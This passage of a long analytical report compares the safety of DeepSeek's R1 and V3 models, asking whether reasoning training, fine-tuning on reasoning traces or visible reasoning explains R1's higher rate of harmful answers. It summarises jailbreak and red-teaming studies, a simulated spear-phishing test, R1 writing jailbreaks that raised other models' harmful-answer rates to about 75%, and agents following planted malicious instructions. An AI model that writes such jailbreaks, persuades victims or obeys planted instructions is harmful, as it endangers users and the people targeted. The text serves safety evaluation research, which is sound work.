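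Another researcher could settle this without generating new responses. They could remove the reasoning traces from the outputs that Marjanović's team released and have a judge label the answers alone.

### Whether exposed reasoning explains the CNSafe gap

Ying's team explains its results by claiming that R1's exposed reasoning increases the model's safety risks. It takes the gap of about 30 points between R1 and V3 as the size of the effect.

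The team's experiment doesn't test whether the harm lies in R1's visible reasoning or in its answers, because the team never scored R1 with its reasoning hidden. R1 and V3 also differ in their training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of visible reasoning.

The claim could also mean three things. The trace may itself contain harmful text, as it often did in the tests that scored it separately. Reasoning may lead R1 to give more harmful answers, in which case hiding the trace would not help. Or attackers may learn from the trace how to write better prompts. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* seems to mean the last of these when it warns that transparency can "create new attack vectors". But its tests used a fixed set of prompts, so no attacker read R1's reasoning and revised a prompt in response.

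The team's own jailbreak results also count against a simple version of the claim. R1 showed its reasoning in those tests too, but its attack success rate was generally lower than V3's.

The larger gap in English is loosely consistent with the idea that harmful traces raised R1's unsafe rate. If R1 often wrote no trace in Chinese, a judge would have had less to mark as unsafe. But the same pattern would appear if reasoning made R1's answers less safe, so the pattern can't distinguish between the two explanations.

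### How harmful the unsafe answers are

Unsafe rates don't measure how much harm each response could do. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* measures harmfulness separately, defining it as how much an unsafe response helps with a malicious request.

The researchers measured it on AIR-Bench using only prompts that both models in a pair had answered unsafely. This keeps the comparison from just reflecting which model gives unsafe answers more often. The models' unsafe rates imply that there were between about 550 and 2,760 such prompts for R1 and V3.

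The researchers then scored the responses with two reward models, ArmoRM and QRM, which predict ratings for 19 qualities such as correctness and coherence. They averaged the two ratings for helpfulness. R1's responses scored higher than V3's with both reward models, and the distilled Llama model's scored higher than Llama 3.3's.

Reward models are an imperfect measure of danger. They learn to predict how people or other models would rate a response, and they can't check whether instructions would work. A clear, confident answer with a serious technical error could get a higher rating than a short, correct one.

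The phishing test comes closer to measuring what a model can do. It simulates spear phishing, in which an attacker writes to a particular person to trick them. The model receives a profile of the simulated victim, including their job, interests and way of communicating, and writes to them over several messages. The researchers chose their 200 conversations from 856 cases, split equally among four goals.

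Llama 3.3's grades for R1 and V3, out of five, break down as follows:

| Skill | V3 | R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 2.58 | 3.78 | 1.20 |
| Argumentation | 2.23 | 3.03 | 0.80 |
| Rapport | 1.70 | 1.86 | 0.16 |
| Average | 2.17 | 2.89 | 0.72 |

R1 was much better at persuading and arguing, but hardly better at building rapport. The victim and the grader were both language models, so the scores don't show how many real people R1 would fool.

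Both models attacked in all 200 conversations, so R1 can't have scored higher by refusing less often. The difference mostly reflects how capable the models are. V3 writes no reasoning trace, but it also scored higher than the distilled Llama model, which averaged 1.96. This shows that a stronger chat model can be more effective at fraud than a weaker reasoning model.

A model's willingness to deceive also affects its score. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged only 0.15, mainly because it attempted the deception in just 5% of conversations, so its score is weak evidence of how well it could deceive someone if it tried. Willingness and ability are harder to separate on AIR-Bench, where a detailed harmful answer may come from a model that knows more or from one that withholds less.

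Some tests combine willingness and capability in a single number. The StrongREJECT method, which *FlagEval Findings Report* uses, scores a refusal as zero and other responses by how specific and convincing they are. A model that refuses half the time and otherwise gives excellent instructions can get the same score as one that always gives mediocre instructions.

*DeepSeek-R1* warns that a jailbroken R1 could produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more feasible to carry out. This warning is not a measured result.

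*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also found that R1 can write jailbreaks that work on other models. Marjanović's team showed R1 four existing jailbreaks and had it write new ones, which raised the rate of harmful responses from 0.5% to 73.0% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and from 13.5% to 76.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team didn't test V3 on the same task, so R1's skill at it may not come from reasoning training.

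A model that gives unsafe responses less often can still do as much harm if those responses are more capable. If $p$ is the share of responses that are unsafe and $h$ is the average harm each unsafe response does, the expected harm per request is $p \times h$. On AIR-Bench, $p$ was 61.2% for V3 and 48.4% for R1, so R1's unsafe responses would need to be about 1.26 times as harmful as V3's, on average, to cancel out its lower unsafe rate. The reward models' ratings can't show whether they were, because a rating twice as high doesn't mean that a response does twice as much harm.

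## Whether reasoning training caused the difference

R1 gives harmful answers to direct requests more often than V3 in most tests, but that alone doesn't show that reasoning training made it less safe. DeepSeek built both models from V3-Base, rather than building R1 from V3, and gave each its own fine-tuning data and preference training. Any difference between the two models could therefore explain the gap.

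Better evidence comes from smaller models that researchers tested before and after only one kind of training. R1 was trained with both reinforcement learning on checkable problems and fine-tuning to copy reasoning traces. The tests suggest that such reinforcement learning reduces safety only slightly, while such fine-tuning can reduce it a great deal.

### What else differs between R1 and V3

The published training recipes differ in at least six ways that could affect safety:

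| | V3 | R1 | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 1.5 million examples | About 800,000, three-quarters of them mathematics and code | Wider, if V3 saw more refusals |
| Reasoning traces to copy | Some, from an early R1-series model | About 600,000 | Wider, if copying traces weakens refusal |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | Some, amount unpublished | 1,700 steps, the last 400 mixed with other rewards | Wider, if this training harms safety |
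| Separate safety reward | None described | Yes, in the last 400 steps | Narrower |
| Feedback from the model's own judgements | Yes | None described | Wider, if those judgements covered harm |
| Reasoning before the answer | No | Yes | Unclear |

V3 has probably had a small amount of reasoning training itself, so if such training harms safety, the gap between V3 and R1 understates the effect. R1 also received a safety reward at the end of its training, which would hide part of any harm. The other differences between the models could produce a gap even if reasoning training were harmless.

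Ordinary conversation was also a small part of R1's fine-tuning data when measured in tokens. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, general examples averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 6,100 for mathematics and 7,400 for code. They made up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens. If every token counted equally in training, any refusals among them had little weight.

### Three explanations and what they predict

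One explanation is that reasoning training makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* raises this only as a possibility. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, lists greater susceptibility to jailbreaks among the risks of this kind of training. If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning on checkable problems alone should make a model give more harmful answers.

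Reasoning training had little opportunity to erode R1's refusals in this strict sense. V3-Base had no safety training to lose, and DeepSeek started again from V3-Base for the fine-tuning that produced the finished R1. Reasoning training could therefore have eroded only the refusals the model learned in that fine-tuning, most likely during the 1,300 steps before the safety reward began.

Another explanation is that R1 had too little safety training. Marjanović's team suggests this, and *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* also concludes that R1 needs more safety work. DeepSeek trained R1 with a safety reward, but only briefly. If this explanation is right, a modest amount of extra safety data would close most of the gap, and two models with equal safety training would be about equally safe even if only one of them reasons.

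The remaining explanation is that R1's reasoning leads it to help with harmful requests. A chat model that begins its answer with a refusal usually stops there, while R1 can write hundreds of words about what the user wants before it refuses or complies. Ying's team holds a version of this view. If this explanation is right, R1 would be safer with its reasoning switched off and its weights unchanged.

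All three explanations could be partly true, but they need different remedies. Switching off the reasoning, for example, would not make the model refuse requests it had never learned to refuse.

### Safety before and after reinforcement learning

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), at Amazon Web Services and Duke University, ran the most direct test of whether reasoning training erodes safety. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, they compared Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, and concluded that this training maintains or even improves safety.

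They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in several ways, and it chooses response $r$ with probability $p(r)$. The response has a chance $g(r)$ of earning the reward and a chance $s(r)$ of being safe. The ideal result of training is a model that chooses each response with a new probability:

$$p^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,w(r)}{\sum_{r'} p(r')\,w(r')}, \qquad w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

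Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The change in the safety rate is then:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, w)}{\text{E}[w]}$$

If safe responses are as likely to receive the reward as unsafe ones, the covariance is zero and the safety rate stays the same. For example, suppose a model refuses a harmful request 70% of the time and helps 30% of the time. A reward for correct mathematics gives both responses zero, so they have equal weight and the refusal rate stays at 70%. If training instead gave helping twice the weight of refusing, the model would help 0.6/1.3, or 46%, of the time.

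The formula shows that the reward doesn't favour less safe behaviour, but training could still make the model less safe. The formula treats each prompt separately, while training on mathematics adjusts the same weights that the model uses for everything else. A model that learns to always keep working towards an answer might do the same when asked how to make a weapon, even though nobody rewarded it for that. *DeepSeek-R1* reports one unrewarded side effect of reinforcement learning. Without a separate reward for keeping to one language, a distilled model with seven billion parameters increasingly mixed languages as training went on.

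Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case limit on how much the safety rate can change when safety and reward are related, but the limit is very loose. They set $\beta$ to 0.0001 for their smaller models, so the ideal model would almost always choose a response that earns the reward. If the original model chose such responses 80% of the time, the safety rate could change by up to 50 percentage points. If it chose them half the time, the limit is 100 points, so no change is ruled out.

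The limit also depends on a fixed reference model. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so its penalty limited how far the model could drift within each 400-step stretch, but not over the whole training run. *DeepSeek-R1* says that a model trained for thousands of steps can end up far from where it started.

### What the experiment found

The experimental results are more useful than the theory. Cho and colleagues tested the models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets, covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical danger and other harms. The largest set, with 1,000 prompts, came from BeaverTails, a public collection. A judge model built for HarmBench labelled each response as harmful or not.

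The counts below are approximate because they come from multiplying the published rates by the number of prompts. The last two models are s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B, which other teams made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on reasoning traces.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 848 | 724 | −8.7 |
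| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (a different algorithm) | 848 | 559 | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 369 | 406 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 206 | 239 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 206 | 215 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 139 | 196 | +4.0 |
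| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning on traces (OpenThinker) | 139 | 355 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning on traces (s1.1) | 139 | 625 | +34.3 |

The paper reports that the rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 points after reinforcement learning and rose by an average of 24.8 points after fine-tuning on traces. But the fall comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model that gave harmful answers to 60% of the prompts before the training. In the other four reinforcement learning runs, the rate rose by an average of 2.4 points.

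The three Instruct runs matter most because those models had already been through safety training, so further training could weaken their refusals. Their harmful rate rose by an average of 2.3 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, assuming the sets of responses are unrelated. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose by 4.0 points, or about 3.3 standard errors. All of that rise comes from BeaverTails, where the harmful rate went from 9.9% to 15.7%, while the combined rate on the other four sets hardly changed.

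A second judge model, which scores harmfulness from zero to four, also rated the two Instruct models somewhat more harmful on BeaverTails after training on mathematics, but it rated the code-trained model less harmful. Reinforcement learning therefore probably reduced safety somewhat, but by far too little to overturn the paper's main point, even if its comparison of averages missed the effect. Fine-tuning the same 32-billion-parameter starting model on traces reduced safety about four to nine times as much.

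R1's reinforcement learning may not have been as mild. Cho and colleagues stopped their own training runs early and describe the gains in reasoning as modest at best, so they may have changed the models too little to do much harm. DeepSeek's runs were far larger and changed the model's behaviour far more. The researchers also gave every model a bare prompt ending with an instruction to think step by step, without the formatting that the Instruct models normally receive. This could have affected how often they refused.

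A result from a larger training run slightly supports the view that reinforcement learning need not eliminate a model's tendency to refuse. In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size, both refused 95.0% of direct requests. But this comparison has the same flaw as the one between R1 and V3, since Alibaba may have given QwQ additional safety training. Ying's team also found that QwQ was the least safe model on CNSafe in Chinese.

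### Fine-tuning on reasoning traces

Several studies attribute a loss of safety to "reasoning training", although the models they tested had only been trained to imitate reasoning traces. For example, *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage process in which a developer teaches a chat model to reason and then trains it for safety, and it gives the path from V3 to R1 as an instance. DeepSeek didn't build R1 from V3, so the description fits the models in the paper's experiment better than it fits R1.

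They put 1,000 BeaverTails prompts to three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Before any reasoning training, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 16.7%. The researchers then fine-tuned each reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples and tested it again:

| Reasoning model | Harmful answers | After training on direct refusals | After training on refusals with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
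| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| LIMO-32B | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| R1's distilled version of Qwen 32B | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |

The rate for s1.1 rose by 43.7 percentage points, from 16.7% to 60.4%. Cho and colleagues used a different judge and found a rise of 40.4 points for the same model on their BeaverTails sample. The two teams therefore found similar increases, even though their rates differ.

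In the row for R1's distilled model, Huang and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the model's starting point, but *DeepSeek-R1* lists the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, which had not had the Instruct version's safety training. The difference between 16.7% and 50.7% therefore isn't a loss caused by learning to reason. This comparison has the same problem as comparing R1 with V3, because both compare two models trained separately from the same base model.

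This also weakens the paper's suggestion that better reasoning leads to more harm. Harmfulness rose with accuracy on difficult science questions across the three models, but excluding the distilled model leaves only two data points.

Zhao and colleagues found similar losses with a different measure. They gave direct requests from StrongREJECT to reasoning models and to the chat models they came from, and used GPT-4o to count refusals. OpenThinker-7B refused 37.3%, compared with 95.2% for its chat version. OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B refused 46.0% and 49.4%, compared with 95.0% for their chat version. Refusal rates may understate how safe the responses were, because a model can respond safely without refusing.

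The most relevant model in that study is the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on the same 800,000 examples it used for R1, and in this case did start from a chat model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The refusal rate fell from 95.6% to 89.2% after fine-tuning, a much smaller drop than the other models had. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* also compared these two models on AIR-Bench, and the distilled model's safety rate was about 7 points lower.

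So R1's fine-tuning data did only moderate damage to the safety of a model that had already been trained to refuse. The roughly 200,000 general examples in the data may have helped preserve refusals, or larger models may be more robust. Neither study tests these explanations. R1 itself started from V3-Base, which had few refusals to preserve, so it had to learn them from the same data and the later safety reward.

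Training on reasoning traces can weaken refusal even when the traces contain nothing harmful. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies this problem in Qwen2.5 Instruct models fine-tuned on 10,000 reasoning examples. A keyword search flagged only 146 of those examples, nearly all because the word "ricin" appeared in a question about chemistry or other science. Filtering a dataset like this for dangerous examples would therefore remove almost nothing.

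The reason harmless traces have this effect is less clear. The simplest possibility is that a model trained on thousands of worked answers and hardly any refusals learns to answer every prompt. Reinforcement learning may do less damage because it trains the model on its own outputs and changes it only as much as the reward requires, whereas fine-tuning trains it to reproduce another model's text word for word. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies isolates it.

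### Whether more safety data closes the gap

Huang and colleagues' results support the view that R1 needed more safety data. Five passes over a thousand examples of direct refusals cut s1.1's rate of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, well below the original chat model's 16.7%. The training took ten minutes on eight GPUs. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) likewise gives examples of distilled R1 models that, after safety training, refuse harmful requests the original models complied with.

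This shows that safety data can repair the damage, but not that a lack of it caused the damage. The chat model behind s1.1 had already had safety training, and lost much of the benefit when another team fine-tuned it on reasoning traces. For s1.1, then, the cause is better described as erosion of earlier safety training than as a lack of safety data.

The kind of data also matters. Training on refusals with long reasoning halved s1.1's harmful rate but did not lower LIMO's, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The number of examples was the same in both cases, so the number of DeepSeek's labelled examples, 106,000, is little indication of how well they worked.

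Training s1.1 on direct refusals also cut its average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% its chat model scored before reasoning training. Training it on refusals with long reasoning cut accuracy only to 56.3%. A developer might accept a less safe model to avoid such a loss of accuracy, though DeepSeek said it kept its preference training short because of reward hacking.

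### Switching the reasoning off

To test whether reasoning itself leads a model to comply, Zhao and colleagues inserted the marker that ends the reasoning stage straight after the user's request. The model then had to answer at once, with the same weights as before. Refusals of direct requests rose in every case:

| Reasoning model | Chat version | With reasoning | Reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
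| OpenThinker-7B | 95.2% | 37.3% | 79.8% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.0% | 46.0% | 88.5% |
| s1.1-32B | 95.0% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| R1's distilled version of Llama 70B | 95.6% | 89.2% | 99.2% |

Skipping the reasoning restored roughly three-quarters or more of the refusals that the two OpenThinker models had lost in fine-tuning. Most of their ability to refuse had evidently survived, but they did not use it when they reasoned. For s1.1, skipping the reasoning restored only about a third of the lost refusals. The same kind of training seems able both to weaken a model's ability to refuse and to keep the model from using that ability when it reasons, in proportions that depend on the training data.

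The distilled Llama model refused 28.3% of jailbreaks with its reasoning on and 89.1% with it off. The original Llama chat model refused only 19.5%, so turning the reasoning off can't simply have restored the original model's behaviour.

DeepSeek left the reasoning out of its training examples for simple messages such as "hello". If many of the refusals in its data also lacked reasoning, the model would have learned to treat an empty trace as a cue to refuse. This is a guess, but if it is right, the high refusal rate partly reflects how DeepSeek formatted its examples and is weaker evidence that reasoning is dangerous.

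Skipping the reasoning also made some models much worse at other tasks. The distilled Llama model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 71.6% to 41.2%. A model forced to respond in a way it rarely did during training may behave oddly in general, and a high refusal rate could be part of that odd behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues also report that the models reasoned for longer on requests where they did worse than their chat versions. On direct requests, the distilled Llama model averaged 781 tokens of reasoning in those cases, compared with 505 where it did better. They take this as a sign that too much reasoning is harmful. But once a model starts to comply, it needs to plan its answer, so the longer reasoning could be a result of complying.

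A model designed to work with or without reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, gives a fairer test. In *FlagEval Findings Report*, its results on direct requests were almost the same in both modes. A set of 96 jailbreak prompts had a success score of 25.0% with reasoning and 34.4% without. Reasoning may therefore have made the model harder to jailbreak, but the difference is only about nine prompts and could be due to chance.

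Reasoning therefore does not always make compliance more likely, at least in models that DeepSeek trained to use both modes. It is still plausible that reasoning always has this effect in R1, which had no such training. The simplest test would be to skip R1's reasoning on a set of prompts varied enough to include some that normally draw a harmful answer.

### What DeepSeek's intermediate models suggest

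DeepSeek saved three intermediate versions of R1, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Dev1 is V3-Base after fine-tuning on the few thousand cold-start conversations, and Dev2 is Dev1 after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Dev3 is V3-Base fine-tuned on the main set of 800,000 examples, and the last round of reinforcement learning turned Dev3 into R1.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports 21 scores for each of these models and for R1-Zero, none of them for safety. Some do measure behaviour outside mathematics and code:

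| | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (how often a judge prefers the model's answer) | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard (a similar test with harder questions) | 77.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is reasoning training at full scale from a known starting point. It raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 59.0% to 74.0% but hardly changed how well it followed instructions, and it had small and opposite effects on the other two tests. If safety behaved the same way, pure reasoning training would not have changed it much. This is only an analogy, because a model can follow instructions as well as before and still become more likely to help with a crime.

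R1's ordinary conversation changed most in the final round, when DeepSeek added the rewards for helpfulness and safety and R1's AlpacaEval score rose by 25.5 points. If DeepSeek sampled its helpfulness and harmlessness questions in proportion to their numbers, R1 trained on helpfulness questions more than five times as often as on harmlessness questions.

The helpfulness reward may have added to the problem. To create training pairs for this reward, DeepSeek had V3 judge which of two answers was more correct, helpful, relevant and concise, and the published instructions don't mention harm. R1 could have learned from this to answer more fully and refuse less, and it might have done the same with harmful requests. But V3 also had preference training, and DeepSeek hasn't published enough about it to show which model was trained more strongly to be helpful.

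### An experiment that would settle the question

A good start would be to run one set of harmful requests on all seven models in the family, which are V3-Base, R1-Zero, Dev1, Dev2, Dev3, R1 and V3. Each comparison would answer a different question:

- Dev1 and Dev2 would show what reinforcement learning on checkable problems does by itself, at the scale DeepSeek used.
- V3-Base and R1-Zero would show the same without any fine-tuning, although V3-Base may refuse so rarely that there is little to lose.
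- V3 and Dev3 would show how much of the gap was already there after fine-tuning, before the last round of reinforcement learning.
- Dev3 and R1 would show the combined effect of that last round. A copy of the model saved just before the safety reward began, if DeepSeek kept one, would separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of the safety and helpfulness rewards.

The test would need about 1,100 requests per model, roughly the size of DeepSeek's in-house test, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unsafe rate from 20% to 25%. The researchers should judge answers separately from reasoning traces, and also run each reasoning model with its reasoning skipped.

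Comparing V3 with R1 can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because DeepSeek also gave them different safety data. To hold that data equal, researchers would have to train new models. They could fine-tune V3-Base on one set of conversations and refusals, make two copies, and give only one of them reinforcement learning on checkable problems. If that copy became less safe than the other, reasoning training would be the cause. They could then train both copies with the same safety reward to see whether the harm lasts. They could also fine-tune a third copy on reasoning traces instead, to see whether the large safety losses in the Qwen models also occur in a model of this size.

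A company or a government institute could afford to repeat R1's training. DeepSeek reports that it took 41,000 GPU hours, or about $82,000 at $2 per GPU hour, not counting R1-Zero or the creation of the fine-tuning data. Getting the data would be harder, because DeepSeek hasn't released it.

Nobody appears to have published results from either version of the experiment. DeepSeek's safety tests include V3 and R1 but not R1-Zero or the three intermediate models. Zhao and colleagues say outsiders struggle to assess models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning because they lack intermediate checkpoints. V3-Base, R1-Zero, R1 and V3 are public, so other researchers could already test four of the seven models, but only DeepSeek can compare Dev1 with Dev2.

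## Whether later versions of R1 closed the gap

In September 2025, one team compared the updated versions, R1-0528 and V3-0324, and found that the gap on direct requests had disappeared. This could be because R1 became safer or because V3 became less safe, and tests comparing the January and May versions of R1 gave conflicting results about which is worse.

### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek released V3-0324 in March 2025 and promised a "major boost in reasoning performance" in its release note (DeepSeek, 2025). The list of improvements, which Notebookcheck (2025) reproduced, doesn't cover how DeepSeek achieved this. *Model Overview*, a page on an unofficial website about the model, attributes the improvement to post-training methods inspired by R1's reinforcement learning, applied to the same base model. SiliconFlow, which hosts the model, also credits reinforcement learning.

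Neither source is strong, but the account is plausible because the original V3 had already learned from an early R1-series model. If the account is right, V3-0324 had more reasoning training than V3. Comparing V3-0324 with R1-0528 would be a weaker test of what reasoning training does, because both models had a good deal of it.

Even less is known about R1-0528, released in May 2025. According to *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it comes from the same late-2024 V3 line as the original R1, with further "algorithmic optimization mechanisms during post-training". It reasons for longer, using nearly twice as many tokens as the original on the 2025 AIME. DeepSeek had not disclosed the fine-tuning data or methods, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the update included extra safety training.

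V3.1 followed in August 2025 and combined a reasoning mode and a non-reasoning mode in one model. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V3.1 Overview*, the user switches between them by changing the chat template (the fixed text placed around each message). Both modes use the same weights, so comparing them avoids most of the training differences that complicate a comparison of R1 with V3.

### The FlagEval test

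*FlagEval Findings Report*, by a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, covers all three models. The team wanted prompts that the tested models could not have seen in training. It gave language models examples from six HarmBench categories and had them write similar requests. It then checked and edited the results by hand, keeping 20 for each category. For a separate set of 96 jailbreaks, it had language models apply tactics from WildTeaming, an earlier study of jailbreaks, and filtered out off-topic or low-risk prompts.

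The team scored responses with the StrongREJECT method:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. The team's printed formula has a misplaced bracket and, taken literally, would give a flat refusal the worst possible score.

The method allows partial scores, but every published score for a category matches a whole number of prompts. Each response therefore seems to have counted as either a full success for the attacker or none at all. The table converts the percentages to counts on that basis:

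| | V3-0324 | R1-0528 | V3.1 without reasoning | V3.1 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 7 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| Cybercrime | 15 | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| Harassment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General harm | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Illegal activity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All 120 direct requests | 37 (30.8%) | 36 (30.0%) | 34 (28.3%) | 32 (26.7%) |
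| 96 jailbreaks | 64 (66.7%) | 38 (39.6%) | 33 (34.4%) | 24 (25.0%) |

On direct requests, V3-0324 and R1-0528 differ by one harmful response in 120, and by no more than one in any category. V3.1 gave only slightly fewer harmful responses in total. It helped with fewer cybercrime requests than the two earlier models, but with more misinformation requests. With only 20 prompts in each category, these two differences could be due to chance.

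The test is too small to show that the gap has closed completely. If the two sets of responses are treated as unrelated, the 95% interval for R1-0528's rate runs from about 12 points below V3-0324's to about 11 points above it. That range includes the 7.6-point gap that DeepSeek found between the original models. Both models answered the same 120 prompts, but accounting for this would rule out a gap of that size only if their results differed on about 26 prompts or fewer.

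The team ran most of its other tests four times and reported the spread of the results. The safety scores have no error bars and are consistent with one response per prompt, so they don't show how much a model's behaviour varies when it is given the same prompt again.

The difference on jailbreaks is much clearer. R1-0528 complied with 26 fewer prompts than V3-0324, a difference of about 3.9 standard errors. The original R1 had also resisted some sets of jailbreaks better than V3, so the May update may not have caused this difference.

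The comparison is somewhat uncertain because of how the team accessed the models. DeepSeek's own service had just replaced V3 and R1 with V3.1, so the team used both that service and other hosts. If the team ran V3.1 on DeepSeek's service and the older models elsewhere, an external filter could have made V3.1 look safer. But DeepSeek had reported jailbreak success rates below 5% for V3 and R1 with its filter on, so V3.1's rates of 25% and 34% suggest that any filter had little effect here.

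### Whether R1 improved or V3 got worse

The gap could have closed because R1 improved or because V3 got worse. FlagEval's prompts may also simply have differed from those in tests that found a gap. The best available check is to compare FlagEval's results with those of *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, since both teams used the same six HarmBench categories. These are the rates of harmful responses:

| Category | V3 | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 |
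|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 3.6% | 45.0% | 46.4% | 40.0% |
| Misinformation | 50.0% | 35.0% | 58.8% | 35.0% |
| Cybercrime | 35.0% | 75.0% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Harassment | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| General harm | 4.8% | 25.0% | 9.5% | 25.0% |
| Illegal activity | 3.4% | 0.0% | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Plain average | 17.0% | 30.8% | 29.1% | 30.0% |

R1's average barely changed, while V3's rose by almost 14 points. Taken at face value, these figures show that the gap closed because V3 became as unsafe as R1.

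The two studies used different prompts and judges, so the comparison needs care. In the other five categories, the rates for the two models moved in the same direction or hardly moved, as one would expect if one set of prompts was harder. For example, V3 and R1 both did worse on cybercrime in the FlagEval test and better on misinformation.

The weapons and drugs category doesn't fit this pattern. V3's rate rose from 1 request in 28 to 9 in 20, while R1's fell slightly. This category accounts for about 8 of the 13 points by which the average gap changed. V3-0324 may have become much more willing to answer such requests. Or FlagEval's requests may have been harder to recognise as dangerous, and R1-0528 may have improved enough to offset that.

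The first explanation fits what is known about V3-0324's training, if more reasoning training makes a chat model behave more like R1. It also fits Jiang and colleagues' test of technical hazards, in which V3-0324 did only about five points better than R1. But neither study included the December V3, so they don't show that V3 changed.

Tests of both R1 versions give a more direct answer to whether R1 improved. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, published a report on each version. Both reports describe 39 tests with over 1,600 prompts. The numbers of failures also imply equal numbers of prompts for each version, at least in the two categories where they can be checked, so the company probably used the same suite. A higher pass rate is safer:

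| Category | R1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| Security and access control | 75% | 68% |
| Compliance and legal, including illegal content | 48% | 29% |
| Trust and safety, including harmful content | 56% | 39% |

R1-0528 did worse in all three categories. The results in Promptfoo's *DeepSeek R1 Security Report* and *DeepSeek R1 (May 28th Update) Security Report* imply about 718 prompts in the compliance category, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 19-point drop there. But these categories cover much more than harmful requests, and Promptfoo has an interest in finding problems because it sells security testing.

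CL Security Labs, a little-known group, also found the May version worse. Attacks succeeded against it 16.7% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the original. Those percentages match 7 and 3 successes in 42 attempts, so the result may be based on very few prompts.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached the opposite conclusion in September 2025. It tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, and described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using a company's service, so the tests did not involve DeepSeek's external filter.

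R1-0528 was the most secure of the three models, but it was still much less secure than the US models. It responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models. The original R1 could not have responded to more than 100%, so R1-0528 was at most six points better on this measure. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

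CAISI's announcement quotes the US commerce secretary celebrating American dominance in AI, which is a reason to be cautious about its comparison of DeepSeek's models with US ones. National rivalry is less likely to have affected the ranking of DeepSeek's own models. But CAISI didn't test V3 or V3-0324, so its results don't show whether R1 caught up with V3.

R1-0528's jailbreak rate was 94% in CAISI's test and 39.6% in FlagEval's. CAISI's figure is for one very effective technique, while FlagEval's covers a mixture of tactics. Even the ranking of DeepSeek's later models seems to depend on the attack, since V3.1 did better than R1-0528 on FlagEval's jailbreaks in both modes but not on CAISI's.

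There is therefore no good evidence that the May update made R1 safer on direct requests. Testing V3, V3-0324, R1 and R1-0528 on the same large set of prompts would show which model changed. This test is possible because DeepSeek has published the weights of all four.

### The same model with and without reasoning

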